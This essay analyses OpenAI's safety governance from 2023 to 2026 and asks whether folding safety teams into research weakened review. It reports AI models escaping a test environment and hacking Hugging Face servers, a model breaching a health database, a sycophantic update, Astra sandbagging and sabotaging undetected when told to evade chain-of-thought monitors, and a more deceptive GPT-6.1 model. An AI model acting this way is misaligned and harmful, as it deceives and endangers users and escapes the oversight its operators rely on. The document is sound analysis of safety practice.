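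At the trial, Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. OpenAI had announced the model 11 days before the board fired Altman. The lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume the claim was true, and the expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That principle is sensible, but the exchange doesn't show that Altman skipped the review. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the verdict doesn't establish what happened with GPT-4 Turbo either, because Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. An independent inquiry into the allegations behind Altman's removal might have helped, but it ended without a written report,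 according to Tech Brew.

The board's power was badly suited to a dispute about one model. Directors who thought a release had skipped its review could complain, or they could fire the chief executive and risk the company. Delaying a single launch would have been far less disruptive, and OpenAI gave a board committee the power to do so the following year.

### Superalignment and its computing power

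In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Tech Brew, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that the team got about 1–2%, much of it on the oldest hardware.

The shortfall may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. If the company's total then grew fivefold, the full promised amount would have been 4% of the new total. A share of 1–2% would still be well short of that, and the team had to compete for computing power with the people building products.

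The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had existed for ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its main research division instead of keeping them separate. Holmes, a reporter for The Information, thought critics had good reason to doubt this, partly because the new structure seemed to give Altman more power.

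The Superalignment team did research and did not review releases, so its dissolution is only indirect evidence about separating safety review from deployment advocacy. It does show that a budget promise gives little assurance when the people who made it can decide each month whether to keep it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

A different OpenAI group, the Preparedness team, tested models for catastrophic risks. Its first big job was testing GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. A *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal describes how the tests went.

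OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The testers finished in one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously for the company, agreed that the schedule was "squeezed" but said a week was enough. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners."

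The Preparedness team had anticipated the problem. In April, its representative and OpenAI's leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the new Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results.

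The fallback plan was a good idea because it made a bad result much easier to act on. OpenAI could have launched a different model on the same day, so the reviewers wouldn't have had to cancel the party. But such a plan only helps if the tests are good enough to find the problem. Most of the staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did, but we can learn little from that about whether a week of testing would be enough for a more dangerous model.

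OpenAI's safety structure then changed several times in a few months. In May 2024, the company created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. In July, it moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, to other work. In September, Altman left the committee, which became an independent board committee with authority to delay launches (Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). In October, Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded his team.

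Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified that OpenAI let its staff look for other jobs in the company, but that she found none where she could do the work she wanted. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that OpenAI's safety approach was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had more separation on its board, which met a few times a year, but fewer separate teams among its staff.

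### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI reorganized more of its safety work in early 2025. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Preparedness, had left that post to become an intern on a health care team, according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread the Preparedness team's work across several teams. A former employee said that even insiders struggled to find out what the company had promised and whether it had kept those promises.

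In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model." CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes tests by the security firm SplxAI in which GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier models, and therefore which ones need a report, though it may well have been right that GPT-4.1 added no catastrophic risk. Earlier that year, it had released a research tool weeks before publishing a report that described the tool as a frontier model. Nobody has shown that OpenAI classified GPT-4.1 as it did to avoid scrutiny, but a company could evade its own review by classifying models this way.

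OpenAI made a worse mistake within two weeks. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, praise foolish plans, and encourage people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

According to the post-mortem, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers who tried it by hand thought it felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the good results over a few testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

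One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The trial with users had much the same bias, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well in it. The testers' impressions were some of the only evidence that didn't depend on what users liked.

It isn't obvious that OpenAI should have known this at the time. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers object to 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. An update they object to then has only about a 12% chance of being bad. Even that was probably a good enough reason to wait, because delaying a minor update by a week does little harm, while a bad one reaches hundreds of millions of people.

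OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when metrics looked good. It said it would formally approve a model's behavior before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add tests for flattery. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early, and to announce even small changes.

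These were good changes, but they gave more weight to a type of objection without giving particular people more authority. OpenAI's post-mortem didn't identify who had overruled the testers or who would make the decision next time. This is the clearest mistaken release in OpenAI's record, because the company agrees that it made the wrong choice. But the evidence doesn't support blaming the structure. There is no sign that managers silenced the testers, and an independent reviewer with the same vague impression might have found it just as hard to win the argument.

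### Safety staff join the research division

In early 2026, OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, which it had created in 2024 to promote the company's goal of benefiting humanity. The team did not review models. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the seven members moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist." In the same month, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

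In the July reorganization, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. The new reporting line reduced separation as defined here, because a research team and the people who assess its model could now have the same boss two or three levels up.

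OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether a change at the end of July disbanded OpenAI's Preparedness team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Neither side disputes that different senior people now handle each risk. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

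The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team. In April 2025, OpenAI had already described Preparedness as spread over several teams, so the July change may have been less of a break than the headlines suggested. Whether anyone still assesses all of a model's risks together matters more. According to The Next Web, nobody did, but OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain does.

### Who slowed Astra down

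These changes came during OpenAI's most serious safety incident so far. In July, the company disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in happened during testing, so a review that began only when a model was ready for customers would have come too late.

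The August slowdown of Astra, over the model's hacking abilities, delayed both training and research. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It also paused many Astra experiments until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with those for safety research. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). One employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research," according to Axios.

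OpenAI has not disclosed who made these decisions. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) uses "us" for whoever concluded "last night" that Astra might be at the critical level, and the later announcements use "we." Under the company's written rules, the Safety Advisory Group would have advised OpenAI's leaders, who would have made the decisions. The announcements don't mention what the group recommended. The slowdown shows that safety evidence could change the company's plans, but not whether reviewers had to overcome opposition.

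OpenAI was more specific about who can stop a model while it is running. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to stop, whereas before the Columbia accident NASA's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The research team knows the most about the model, but it also loses time when the model stops, and the word "expected" leaves a manager who is in a hurry some room not to pause.

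OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and admitted that it had become harder to monitor. Monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected (OpenAI). The company still considered Astra safer than its predecessor because it broke fewer rules in ordinary tests.

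One of the most reassuring results needed a correction. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack nearby systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that seeing no failures does not prove a model reliable. A model can do well on a test that resembles its training and badly elsewhere. OpenAI deserves credit for clarifying this, but the explanation would have been more useful before the release.

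### The launch OpenAI called off

Later that month, OpenAI went further and abandoned the October launch of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said that the model was less lazy than the previous one but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized limits and reporting what it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was also more deceptive in tests. Both accounts appear in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026).

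This is the only hold in OpenAI's history that a named head of safety has explained in public, but Jain may have been announcing what Altman or others had decided. OpenAI also lost relatively little by calling off the launch, since customers could already use GPT-6 Astra and the new model would have been an improvement on it. Altman had just joined other executives in calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI was under scrutiny because one of its models had broken into an Australian health database. Even people who badly wanted a new model to sell might have preferred not to launch a more deceptive one that month.

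| When | Who reviewed | Decision | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | Joint board with Microsoft | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval | Test confirmed by Microsoft; what OpenAI's leaders knew is disputed |
| November 2023 | Joint board, with the nonprofit board above it | Released GPT-4 Turbo | Lack of review alleged in court but not established |
| May 2024 | Preparedness team and the new Safety Advisory Group | Released GPT-4o after a week of tests | Time confirmed; whether it was enough is disputed |
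| April 2025 | Several teams, with the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance | Released a flattering update and withdrew it | Confirmed by OpenAI, which called it a mistake |
| August–September 2026 | Safety teams under a vice president of research and safety | Slowed GPT-6 Astra, then released it with stronger safeguards | Confirmed; OpenAI has not named who decided |
| September 2026 | The same teams | Called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Confirmed; greater deception reported by the *Wall Street Journal* |

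### Two readings of the 2026 changes

Supporters of integration can point out that OpenAI's most cautious decisions came when its safety staff were closest to its researchers. The Next Web mostly criticized the change but also gave the case for it. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and its members may know less about a model than the engineers do. OpenAI's earlier history gives this some support, because Microsoft bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, which was the furthest of these reviewers from the people building the models.

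The opposing view is that integration has removed people who could object without first asking a research executive. Jain's teams now depend on Glaese's willingness to back them. That may work well while Glaese, Chen and Altman all want to be careful, as they seem to have been in September. The arrangement would face a harder test if safety staff wanted to hold back a model the company needed to keep up with a competitor. Nothing in the public record shows that this has happened since July.

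The Next Web suggested watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. The GPT-6.1 decision is an unclear case. The *Journal* reported it first, and OpenAI confirmed it later the same day, just before its annual developer conference, where it might have announced the decision anyway.

### A resignation and three dismissals

Within about a week of the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI lost four people who worked on safety. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," an approach he thought was no longer good enough, and that it was sprinting "from one launch to the next." *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with slow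 planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. If he is right, the problem is more that everyone was working too fast than that advocates overruled reviewers. A separate reporting line would do little to fix that unless the reviewers could also change the schedule.

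The other three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, were safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), early reports suggested that some material had gone to an outside safety organization. On October 8, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They gave a separate account of each dismissal (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

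Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident. The letter says that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the company to remove that access, opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about new model designs to the press.

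OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, while Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' statements.

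Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI hasn't published the policies or its findings. Both accounts could also be true. The researchers might have broken a written rule that many colleagues also ignored, and OpenAI might have enforced it only when the sharing became inconvenient. It would help to know whether anyone outside the safety teams had done the same things and kept their job. California's ban on retaliation probably wouldn't settle the dispute, because it is mostly about what the researchers shared with other organizations.

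The dismissals could discourage reviewers whatever the motive. A safety researcher who has to work with outside evaluators but doesn't know which conversations could end their career will share less, so the evaluators will learn less about the model. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would help honest employees and make it easier to discipline the others.

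The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's public promise, made on September 12, to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They worried that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR or limit what it could see. OpenAI doesn't seem to have dropped METR, which was among the evaluators it named in November. It is still unclear whether METR can see as much as it did during the Hugging Face investigation.

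### Why the order of events doesn't prove a cause

A reorganization shortly before one of these decisions is weak evidence that the two were connected, because OpenAI reorganizes so often. Changes to its safety bodies, or to who led them, took place or became public in eight of the 35 months from November 2023 to September 2026. Twenty of the 35 months either included such a change or came within two months after one. A launch on a random date would therefore have had a 57% chance of closely following a reorganization, even if the two were unrelated.

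The August slowdown followed the July reorganization, but OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face break-in and the alarming results from Astra's tests. Those reasons could easily have led the company to slow down under its 2024 structure as well. The reorganization may also have made the slowdown easier, or a separate safety team might have asked for it sooner.

The models also changed. GPT-4o was unlikely to reach a critical level of hacking ability, so the lack of a long pause in 2024 doesn't show that reviewers were weaker then. OpenAI also had more reason to be seen as careful in 2026, because governments were asking questions and the company was expected to list on the stock market.

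We know about the rushed tests of GPT-4o because unhappy employees talked to a newspaper, while most of what we know about August 2026 comes from OpenAI's own announcements. A company usually describes its own caution more generously than its critics would. OpenAI could make the two periods easier to compare by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's past recommendations, perhaps a year after each launch and without the technical details. Readers could then see how often the group recommended waiting, and whether the company's leaders followed its advice more or less often after safety moved into research.
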